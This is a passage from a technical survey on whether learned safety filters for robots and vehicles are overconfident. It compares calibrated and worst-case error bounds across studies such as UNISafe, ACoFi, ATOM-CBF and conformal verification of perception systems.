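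| Allowance | Value | Runs with all errors within it | Safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every episode, without κ | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every episode, with κ | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Changing the controller invalidated the bound from the first calibration, which covered two-thirds of runs instead of nine-tenths. Increasing the allowance by 6% restored the coverage. But all three calibrated allowances kept every run safe, so the maze results show that the repair improves coverage, but not that it prevents collisions. The barrier condition assumes that the whole error points straight at the obstacle, whereas an error caused by rotating the motion points partly sideways. This may have left enough extra margin to keep runs safe even when the error exceeded the bound.

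In a second test, on a simulated pendulum, the three final allowances were almost identical, between 0.527 and 0.528. All three kept the pendulum stable in every run, whereas it stayed stable in only 36% of runs with no allowance. Hsu and Tsukamoto had used a similar pendulum to demonstrate calibrating once, so that method was not likely to fail here.

Neither test used a value of κ that the theory clearly supports. In the maze, κ was 0.3, just under the limit of 1/3 below which the proof of convergence applies. But for the maze's 12-second runs and the robot's steering gain of 0.6, the exponential formula gives a κ in the hundreds. For the pendulum, κ was 0.8, which is above the limit. The allowance settled in both cases, so the real sensitivity was probably far lower than the formula gives. A designer who relies on such an estimate assumes that the errors will change slowly rather than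 not at all, which is a weaker assumption and one that further runs can test.

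## When learned safety margins are overconfident

A safety margin is overconfident if the system does worse than the margin states. Any of these observations would show it:

- More runs end in failure than the stated rate allows.
- Errors exceed the stated bound more often than they should.
- The safety value is positive in a state from which failure follows.

It takes many runs to show that a bound fails more often than its stated rate. If a bound's true failure rate is the stated 10%, 100 independent runs will produce 14 or more failures about one time in eight, but 20 or more only about one time in 500. An unlucky calibration set can also make a single bound too small, so to show that the method itself is overconfident, testers have to repeat the calibration as well as the runs.

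A Hamilton–Jacobi value does not express a probability, so a single crash from a state with a positive value shows that the value was too high, provided that the system was following the safest policy. That policy is usually unknown for a learned filter, which relies on a learned backup policy instead. A crash under the backup policy shows that the value was too high for that policy, which is the error that matters for the filter.

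A margin can also fail in conditions it was never meant to cover. An error bound calibrated on dry roads does not apply on ice, so an error there that exceeds the bound does not show that the bound is wrong. This defence is weaker for a safety value if the filter still computes it on ice and acts on the result.

Few learned filters state a probability of collision, so most of the evidence concerns error bounds and safety values.

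### Errors in the learned value

The most direct test of a learned value is to run the backup policy from many states and record how close it comes to failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, did this for a simulated car that overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. They trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own backup policy. They then compared each network's learned values with the outcomes from 10,000 starting states.

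In about 6% of those states, the worst network overestimated the value by more than 2.37, and the best network by more than 0.87. Values are scaled to ten times the distance to the nearest hazard, so these overestimates correspond to 0.24 and 0.09 units on a road 2 units wide. The filter had the car's exact state and the correct equations of motion, so the errors came from training alone.

Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a correction to subtract from the learned value. A filter switches to the backup policy if the corrected value for the next state is zero or less. Without a filter, the car hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. With the five filters, corrected for 94% coverage, the rates were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%, and the car completed the manoeuvre in every other run.

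The filter with the 22% violation rate had the largest correction. Raising the coverage, which makes the correction larger, did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran only 50 trials, and a filter that switches earlier puts the backup policy in states that were rare in its training. Chance could easily explain the differences between the four better filters, but is unlikely to explain the difference between one violation and 11. The 22% rate is consistent with the stated 94% coverage, which applies to the value at a single state and not to a run of up to 200 steps.

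They also combined the five networks into one filter, which keeps the task policy in control as long as at least one corrected value is positive. The filter's decision therefore depends on the highest of the five values. If each corrected value is too high in 6% of states, the highest could be too high in as many as 30%. In the experiment the combined filter still did well, with violations in 4% or 6% of runs, depending on how freely it could switch between backup policies.

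The last step is to run the finished filter many times and count the violations. If two of 50 runs end in a violation, for example, the probability that a run is safe is at least 88%, with 95% confidence. Errors in the learned value cannot inflate this bound, because it is calculated from the observed violations. The bound holds only for runs that start in the same range of traffic situations as the test runs.

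### Actions the training data did not cover

A robot that works from camera images has no exact equations for predicting the next image, so some filters use a world model. This is a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change them. The value network then trains on the world model's predictions, so it learns their errors too.

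*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model had to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A value network trained on such predictions can output a positive safety margin for a car that is about to enter the region.

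Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero. UNISafe then replaces the distance to failure ℓ with

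min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε, so the resulting value steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to set the disagreement threshold ε. In a chosen fraction of similar runs, disagreement should stay below ε for at least a chosen fraction of the steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often dangerous, unfamiliar actions also fall below ε, because the calibration data contain no such actions.

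Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a car simple enough to compute the true value. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 57%. Lowering it by 0.3 instead reduced that share only to 4% and increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 15%. The calibrated threshold was therefore a good compromise here, though the guarantee does not ensure that.

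In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, including some failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter of the same kind that does not use uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions overridden |
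| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, disagreement measured by variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, a difference far too large to be chance over 1,000 runs, but it still failed in one run in five. This does not contradict its calibration, because UNISafe has no stated failure rate. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, and that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

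The UNISafe filter was also tested on a real arm that removes blocks from a Jenga tower. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe in replays of 50 recorded command sequences that had made it collapse.

### Readings unlike the training data

A similar problem arises when a network estimates the state from unfamiliar sensor readings. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a network to estimate the distance and direction of an obstacle from a laser scan with 1,080 beams. They trained it on circles with a radius of 10 to 50 cm and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m.

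Yun and Azizan start from the barrier filter of Dean and colleagues, in which the allowance grows in proportion to a fixed bound on the estimation error. They replace this bound with one that depends on how unfamiliar the reading is. They use calibration data to find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty score, separately for distance and direction. During driving, they multiply these ratios by the current score to get the error bounds.

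The score came from either the disagreement within an ensemble or SCOD, which uses a single network and compares the local shape of the network's loss function at the new reading with its shape on the training data. Each column of the table covers 1,000 simulated runs of a small racing car.

| Outcome | Ordinary filter, familiar obstacles | Ordinary filter, new obstacles | SCOD, new obstacles | Ensemble, new obstacles |
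| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 100% | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 0% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 0% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance errors within the bound | – | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Direction errors within the bound | – | – | 54.4% | 99.99% |

The ordinary filter has no allowance for error, and its perfect record on circles did not predict its 18% collision rate on other shapes. The SCOD error bound was overconfident, failing to cover the true distance about four times out of five, yet the car never collided in these runs. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal. As in the Segway test, the errors may have been in less dangerous directions than the filter allows for.

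The ensemble was too cautious instead. Its members disagreed so much more on the new shapes that the allowance left the car stuck in two-thirds of the runs.

SCOD's good results also depended on which calibration data Yun and Azizan kept. They discarded readings whose uncertainty score was more than one standard deviation from the average. When they kept nearly all the readings, the distance ratio more than doubled, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. The readings that caused this had very low scores but substantial errors. Removing them makes the filter more useful, but they are the cases in which the score fails to reflect the error.

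In a second simulation, a four-legged robot estimated an obstacle's position from camera images while its task controller was set to steer towards the obstacle. The network had trained on a sphere in high-contrast scenes, and the test used a cube in something like dense fog. Over 100 trials, the ordinary filter's collision rate rose from 2% in familiar scenes to 97% in the fog, while both adaptive filters had no collisions. The robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that stopped it would have scored equally well.

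### Networks that agree and are wrong

An uncertainty score helps only if it rises when the model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a test in which the score does not rise when it should. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. After training, they added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

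UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone. It stayed below its calibrated threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over many positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between scores inside and outside the zone.

The ensemble was trained on data in which the car always moved at its normal speed, so all its members predict that speed even when slippery ground changes how the car responds to commands. Their disagreement depends on the current latent state and the proposed action, which can both look familiar on slippery ground. Adding more networks trained on the same data would not help.

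This demonstration covers a single drive. It refutes the idea that low disagreement implies an accurate model, but it does not measure how often a model with low disagreement is inaccurate. UNISafe was calibrated for runs like the training runs, and Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that no unknown disturbances occur, so their claims do not cover the slippery zone. However, the filter had no way to detect that it was operating outside the conditions they cover.

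### A value checked against its own target

A filter can check its learned value while the system runs. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the filter, called ACoFi, predicts a value Q for the proposed action. One step later, it uses the new observation to compute a target,

R = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ℓ, V(next state)},

from the same discounted equation that trained the value network. The score max{Q − R, 0} measures how much too high the prediction was. An adaptive conformal update turns recent scores into a correction q. The task policy stays in control only while its Q exceeds q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ. Here ε is a small threshold that the designer sets for the learned value, and ℓ is the present distance to failure, so the required Q changes from step to step.

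Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed-threshold filter on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles. At every step, they varied the speed at random between zero and twice its normal value, changed the steering by a random amount up to a full steering command, or did both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Condition | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
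| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Without a filter, there were between 15 and 20 low-value steps per run, meaning steps on which the learned value fell below the threshold. The car reached all five goals in every run under every policy, so the extra caution did little to hinder it. However, the count of low-value steps doesn't measure collisions, and the paper's guarantee also concerns the learned value. If that value is too high, both the experiment and the guarantee can look better than they should.

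The check responds well to a sudden drop in the learned value, but it is also weak against errors that are the same in every state. If the learned value is 1 m too high everywhere, Q is 1 m too high, but so is V for the next state, which makes R too high by γ times 1 m. With γ = 0.98, as in these experiments, the score reflects only 2 cm of the 1 m error. This holds as long as the value stays below the present distance ℓ, because otherwise the minimum cuts it off.

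Cao and Bansal raise the same objection, using their slippery car example. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so the filter did not adapt and the car crashed. The value network had learned from a world model with the wrong speed, and its predictions agreed with targets computed from the same network. Cao and Bansal conclude that the score measures whether the network is consistent with itself.

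The two sets of results are compatible. Random changes in speed and steering differ from step to step, and some cause sudden drops in the learned value that the score can detect. The slippery zone produces the same error at every step. The implementations also differed, because Cao and Bansal trained ACoFi's value network with a different world model from the one in the original experiments.

### Comparing predictions with observations

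Cao and Bansal propose measuring the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the new image. The adaptive conformal update turns recent differences into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. An upper limit on the radius, calibrated on whole runs, keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

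The difference rose sharply as soon as the slippery car entered the zone. The lowest value within the radius fell, the backup policy took over early, and the car avoided the obstacle.

This corrects for part of the problem. The search covers other possible next states, but it still uses the old value for each one, which was learned for a car that moves at normal speed from then on. The search also moves down the slope of the value, so it may miss the lowest value. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

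The paper proves a limit on how often the difference exceeds the radius. With the settings used for a simulated robot arm, the limit is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a filter that changes the robot's behaviour can violate this assumption. A guarantee this loose is unlikely to be overconfident, but it is weak evidence of safety.

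#### The simulated arm

The arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 failed. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe, ACoFi and the unfiltered task policy, first under normal conditions and then with added errors. The added errors were a real time step half or twice as long as the model's, and images that arrived two or four steps late.

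In one run under normal conditions, LatentSafe's overconfident value stayed above the switching threshold until the vase had tilted too far to recover, so the backup policy took over too late. The new filter intervened earlier, and the arm placed the globe without knocking the vase over.

Across all runs under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often left the task unfinished. Ensemble disagreement had given no warning about the slippery zone, but on this more complicated task it crossed the threshold so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled.

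When Cao and Bansal added errors, the new filter also left more runs unfinished. After an intervention, the task policy had to continue from a position its training had not prepared it for.

#### The real arm

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and an attempt failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. Cao and Bansal then replayed recorded commands through each of four filters, using 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

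| Condition | Failed attempts that the filters rescued |
| --- | --- |
| Like the training data | Many with every filter |
| Tomato jerked out of the pan | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Images ten steps late | Many with the new filter, at most half as many with any other |

At 15 steps a second, ten steps take two-thirds of a second. UNISafe handled the jerk well, probably because such a movement is unlike the training data. A late image, however, looks normal. In an example that Cao and Bansal describe, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold although the model's predictions were wrong, and ACoFi's score barely changed.

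With 20 recordings per condition, each recording counts for 5 percentage points, so small differences between the filters mean little. The test also could not reproduce the stalling from the simulation, where the task policy kept responding to new images, because replayed commands do not react to what the robot does. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

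#### An error the comparison would miss

A comparison between predictions and observations depends on the observations being right. Suppose the braking car's range finder always reads 2 m too long, so it reads 25 m when the car is 23 m from the wall. At 20 m/s, the model predicts a reading of 23 m after a tenth of a second, and the sensor reads 23 m. The prediction error is zero, although the car is only 21 m from the wall. A constant offset in a learned sensor could go undetected in the latent comparison in the same way. Late images are easier to detect, because they stop matching the commands the arm has just carried out.

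### Stated rates that held

ACoFi's second experiment suggests that learned margins are not always overconfident. A simulated car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. Huriot and colleagues made 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each of five target miss rates between 10% and 50%. The theorem limits the long-run share of steps on which the task policy's action leads to a learned value below the threshold. The paper reports a slightly different quantity, the share of all steps with a negative learned value, which ranged from 2.0% to 5.4%. This share was well below the target at every setting and lowest at the strictest target.

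The car reached far fewer goals with a safety filter. Without one, it reached 5.9 goals per run. With ACoFi, it reached between 0.8 and 1.3, and the backup policy was in control more than 40% of the time. With the fixed threshold, it reached 1.2, and the learned value fell below zero on 14% of steps. Most of the loss therefore came from filtering with this value network and backup policy, not from the conformal correction.

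The result does not establish how often the car collided. A margin's guarantee about the learned value can hold even when that value is wrong about the obstacle, so a full test would also compare the learned value with real outcomes, as Tabbara and colleagues did on the highway.

### Sensor and actuator errors together

These experiments tested errors in different parts of the control loop, but none of the five studies varied sensor error and actuator error together. The highway filters had errors only in the learned value, and UNISafe's own tests concerned errors in the learned dynamics. The new obstacle shapes and the fog caused sensor errors. The random steering in ACoFi's first experiment was in effect an actuator error. Huriot and colleagues combined random steering with random speed, but their tests included no sensor error. Cao and Bansal tested late images and a change in the dynamics,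 but no actuator error.

Two errors together can do more harm than the sum of their separate losses of margin, because one can hide the other from a filter that flags unexpected measurements. Suppose the braking car starts 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its model expects full braking at 10 m/s². After one second, the model predicts a distance of 10 m. If the brakes deliver only 85%, the true distance is 9.25 m, and an accurate sensor would reveal the difference. But if the reading also arrives about 64 milliseconds late, it shows 10 m, as predicted, and a check on distance alone would find nothing wrong. A speed reading with the same delay would still reveal the fault, because it would show about 12 m/s where the model predicts 10.

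## How calibrated bounds are tested against worst-case bounds

An error usually stays within a calibrated bound and always stays within a worst-case bound. The true worst case is usually unknown for a control loop that contains a neural network, so testers can't measure either bound against it directly and can only find lower and upper limits on it. An attack searches the allowed errors for the most harmful one, and because the harm it finds is real, the worst case is at least that bad. A verifier calculates a set that contains every possible outcome, so the worst case is no worse than the worst outcome in that set.

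The one-variable loop that halves its distance x from a target at every step, with a sensor error of at most 0.1, illustrates each kind of result. After ten steps, an attacker who holds the error at its limit has pushed x to 0.10. A verifier that accounts for how the command depends on the state gives an upper bound of 0.10, which matches the attack and so establishes the worst case. A verifier that treats the command as unrelated to the state gives 63.3, so the worst case could be anywhere from 0.10 to 63.3. If the errors are independent from step to step and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, a calibrated 95% bound on x is about 0.06.

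The calibrated bound is valid even though it is smaller than the harm the attack caused. It covers 95% of outcomes under random errors, which hardly ever stay at their limit for several steps in a row. If there were a wall 0.08 from the target on one side, random errors would push the system past it about 0.1% of the time, while the attacker would do so on every run. Which figure matters depends on whether anything in the real system behaves like the attacker, as a sensor with a large constant offset would.

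Comparisons of the two kinds of bound use four main measures, and each can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it counts | What a good value can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of new cases in which the true value is within the bound | A bound too wide to use |
| Relative size | Size of the calibrated set divided by that of the verified set | A small set that misses too often |
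| Failure rate under the worst allowed errors | Share of starting states from which some allowed errors cause a failure | An allowed set that is too small |
| Refusals | Share of safe actions that a filter blocks | Unsafe actions that it lets through |

### Random errors and chosen errors

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, describe random and hostile sensor errors with the same mathematics. A function T(y | x) gives the probability of reading y when the true state is x. The policy acts on the reading, so in state x it behaves like an average of what it would do at every possible reading, weighted by T. The robustness regret is the expected reward that this averaging costs:

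ρ = J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩),

where J is the expected total reward and ⟨π, T⟩ is the averaged policy. An attacker is the special case in which T gives a single reading a probability of 1.

Suppose a car's policy brakes when the sensor reports that a wall is near, but the sensor reports "far" 10% of the time when a wall is near. If the errors are random, the policy fails to brake 10% of the time on average and usually corrects itself at the next reading. An attacker who can choose between the same two readings always picks "far", so the car never brakes. The set of possible errors is the same in both cases, so a policy can pass a test with random noise and still fail immediately under attack.

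Low regret, like a large observation radius, proves little on its own, because a policy that ignores its readings has zero regret. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a training algorithm that puts reward first. It looks for policies whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and then looks among them for the one with the lowest regret. The designer can see in advance how much reward may be lost in exchange for the extra robustness.

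Certified defences go further by limiting the effect of every allowed error. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues modelled an adversary who changes the policy's observations but not the true state. They added a training penalty that kept the policy's behaviour at a disturbed reading close to its behaviour at the true one. They bounded the difference over all allowed readings with convex relaxations of the network, which include the linear bounds described earlier. The anti-jamming radio policy of Zhao and colleagues (2025) has a similar guarantee for its choice of action. These certificates cover only the policy's output at one reading, so finding where the system ends up after 100 outputs still requires an analysis of the control loop.

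Attacks can also search over starting states. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied controllers for two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They looked for runs that keep going badly even though the controller's average reward is high. In the worst of these, the system repeats the same motion forever and never reaches its target.

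A simulated loop of this kind could be an artefact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that the loops they found exist. They wrote each loop as a list of states in which each state must lead to the next and the last must lead back to the first. They searched for an approximate list, then used interval arithmetic to prove that an exact list exists within a small, calculated distance of it. The proofs are demanding because the intervals widen at every step. For one bad run of 1,000 steps, they needed 163 binary digits of precision, about three times as many as a computer normally uses.

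Cyranka and colleagues found many such runs for controllers that consist of a short formula, and fewer for deep neural networks. This is inconvenient for engineers who prefer simple controllers because people can read them. The result also shows that an average can hide bad starting states. If these make up 0.1% of the range, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing them all.

### What trials can prove

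Trials can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate at a chosen confidence level. If a system fails on a fraction ε of runs, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1% and N = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests.

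If some runs fail, the tester adds up the probabilities of seeing that many failures or fewer. With k failures in N runs, the limit ε is the smallest value for which

Σ from j = 0 to k of C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ ≤ β,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N, and 1 − β is the confidence. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the tester needs 473 runs with one failure, or 628 with two.

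A test this strict also rejects good systems. A controller that fails on 0.5% of runs, half the allowed rate, gets through 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The result also applies only to runs drawn the same way as the trials, so it doesn't cover conditions chosen by an attacker.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, extend such a test to worst-case disturbances. Their robot discovers obstacles as it moves and must always be able to return to a safe region within a time limit. A neural network predicts the states from which it can do so. To check the prediction, they draw random starting states from the predicted set and simulate one run from each without disturbance. They assume a known limit on how far a disturbance can push the robot off that path by each moment. A run succeeds only if the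 robot would still avoid every obstacle and reach the safe region when pushed as far as the disturbance limit allows.

If 300 such runs all succeed, then with 95% confidence, the robot can get back from at least 99% of the states in the set under any disturbance within the limits. The guarantee is worst-case for disturbances and statistical for starting states. The 1% that may be unsafe is a share of the set's volume, so a robot that spends most of its time in that part would be at much greater risk.

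The test can also be too strict. The limit on the robot's deviation assumes that the robot repeats the commands from the undisturbed run without correcting itself, so the limit grows with time. Another way to reduce unnecessary caution is to test a family of nested sets, from small to large, and keep the largest that passes, as Muenprasitivej and Aksaray do. Testing many sets at 95% confidence each would make a false pass likely, so they use a procedure whose confidence holds for all the sets together.

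### Conformal prediction or a binomial interval

Some researchers have used conformal prediction to answer the same yes-or-no question. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that this does not give a valid safety guarantee. They criticise three works from 2024, by Lin and Bansal, Chilakamarri and colleagues, and Vincent and colleagues, which all rely on Vovk's result about coverage given the calibration data.

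The counterexample uses two calibration runs. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe, and conformal prediction returns the set of outcomes to expect from the next run. At the chosen level, the set is {safe} if at least one of the two runs was safe, and {safe, unsafe} if both failed. By Vovk's theorem, for any E chosen in advance, the set contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − E for at least a fraction E² of all possible calibration sets.

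With E = 80%, the theorem guarantees 20% coverage for at least 64% of calibration sets. Suppose the system fails on 90% of its runs. Both calibration runs then fail with a probability of 81%, and the method returns {safe, unsafe}, which is always right. In the other 19% of cases it returns {safe}, which is right only 10% of the time. The theorem holds, since 81% is more than 64%, but only because the method usually gives an uninformative answer.

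Now suppose that one run fails, the other is safe, and the method returns {safe}. The theorem concerns how often the predicted set is good enough, and the useless sets count as good. Coppola and Mazo point out that it does not bound the failure rate. Someone who read it that way would conclude, with 64% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 80%, when the true rate is 90%.

They recommend a binomial confidence interval instead, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit comes from the sum in the previous section. At 64% confidence, this limit rises with the number of failures, from 40% if neither of the two runs fails to 80% if one does and 100% if both do. Over many repetitions of the test, at least 64% of these limits are above the true failure rate, whatever that rate is.

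For one failure in two runs, conformal prediction and the Clopper–Pearson limit give the same figure, 80%, because Vovk's theorem for conformal prediction contains the same binomial sum. Coppola and Mazo reject the claim by Vincent and colleagues that the methods are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, and the two guarantees are indeed different. A figure calculated from that sum can still be correct as a Clopper–Pearson limit, even if the paper that published it justified it with the wrong theorem. The test that Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use has the Clopper–Pearson form, so it does not depend on conformal prediction.

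Coppola and Mazo do not object to conformal prediction when the quantity of interest has a size, such as a position error. In that case there are many possible bounds, and a useful one is rarely trivial.

### Calibrated error bounds inside a verifier

A verifier cannot calculate anything without a limit on the sensor error. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) write that a true worst-case limit for a camera and a neural network may be impossible to get without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. They use a calibrated limit instead, and the verifier accounts for every error within it. If the limit holds throughout 95% of runs, the system stays within the calculated sets throughout at least 95% of runs.

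The size of these sets depends on how the designer divides up the error. A common approach is to calibrate a separate error limit for each time step. Waite and colleagues argue that perception errors depend more on the system's state than on time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed whether the car reaches that speed early or late. They therefore divide the states into regions and calibrate a limit for each.

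For each calibration run, the method records the largest error in each region. With M regions and a total miss rate α, each region gets a miss rate of α/M, and a union bound keeps the total at or below α. Seven regions at a total of 5% leave 0.7% for each, which requires at least 139 calibration runs. More regions separate good readings from bad ones more precisely, but each region's error limit must then hold more often, which makes it larger. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by trying many random sets, then repeatedly combining the best and altering them slightly. It favours boundaries that give small errors early in the run, because an early error has more time to grow.

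The test system was mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from a greyscale image, and the controller received the exact speed. The network had trained on images with varying contrast, but the calibration and test images were blurred, which made its errors much larger in some places than in others. Waite and colleagues used 2,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

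With one limit for the whole track, the set of possible positions grew to a width of 0.939, more than half the length of the track. Separate limits for each time step kept the width to at most 0.225, and separate limits for seven well-chosen regions kept it to 0.115. With only two regions, the width was at least 0.448, about twice that of the time-based method. Seven regions of equal size gave 0.203, so most of the advantage over the time-based method came from where the boundaries were placed.

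In December 2025, the same group published a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues), with a stronger version of the time-based method. That method has to reserve some runs for choosing how to weight the time steps, and the group tried reserving several different amounts.

| Error limits on mountain car | Greatest width | Total width over 90 steps | Test coverage | Computing time |
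| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 6.072 | 95.3% | 100 hours |
| Time-based, 200 runs set aside | 0.177 | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Time-based, 100 runs set aside | 0.225 | 6.611 | 95.3% | 49 hours |

Using seven regions reduced the greatest width by 35% against the better baseline, instead of 49%, and the total width by 21%. Verification also took five times as long. The differences in coverage are small enough to be chance, so more frequent failures of their limits do not alone explain why the state-based sets are smaller.

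The state-based limits' advantage in area almost disappeared on a harder system, a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to turn a corner using a laser scanner. The best state-based limits gave sets with a total area of 2.456 m², 0.5% smaller than the 2.469 m² from the best time-based limits. The state-based limits also gave a larger verified distance from the wall (20.95 cm, compared with 19.82 cm) and higher test coverage (97.5%, compared with 94.6%). Geng and colleagues attribute the excess over 95% to the union bound, which assumes that misses in different regions never occur in the same run.

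### How far verifiers reach

In both case studies, Geng and colleagues replace the perception network with calibrated limits on its error, so the verifier never analyses the network itself. This avoids verifying a network that reads 240,000-pixel images in the mountain car study, and leaves a much smaller problem. The mountain car controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the verifier follows it for 90 steps. The racing car's controller is a rule that steers fully left or fully right, and the verifier follows it for 50 steps, or five seconds. Other tools described earlier handle up to a few hundred neurons, or 72 state variables for 100 steps.

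The range of starting conditions also has to be narrow. For mountain car, Waite and colleagues verified starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range their recorded runs covered. They divided even that interval into 200 pieces and verified each separately.

In the racing car example, the set of possible readings can include some that make the car steer left and others that make it steer right. The verifier then has to follow both branches, and each can divide again at the next step, which is why the calculation grows so quickly. A set that lies across a region boundary causes the same problem because it has two different error limits.

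Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones into a single larger set. With at most 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and gave a total area of 3.885 m². With at most 500, it took 336 hours and gave 2.446 m². Raising the limit from 100 branches to 300 reduced the area by 0.158 m², about 12 times the difference in area between state-based and time-based error bounds. On this system, the looseness of the verifier affected the area much more than the choice of calibration method did.

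### Safe actions refused

A filter that blocks too much is easy to overlook because it rarely causes an accident. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) shows how a filter comes to block actions in a system with a finite number of states, such as an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The filter, called a shield, allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

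If the set contains "left of the line" and "on the line", going straight may be acceptable in both. If the image is so poor that the set also contains "right of the line", no action may be acceptable in all three. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state. They suggest that the system could then hand over to a human or abort, and that designers should check before deployment how often stuck states occur. Higher coverage requires larger sets, which makes stuck states more common.

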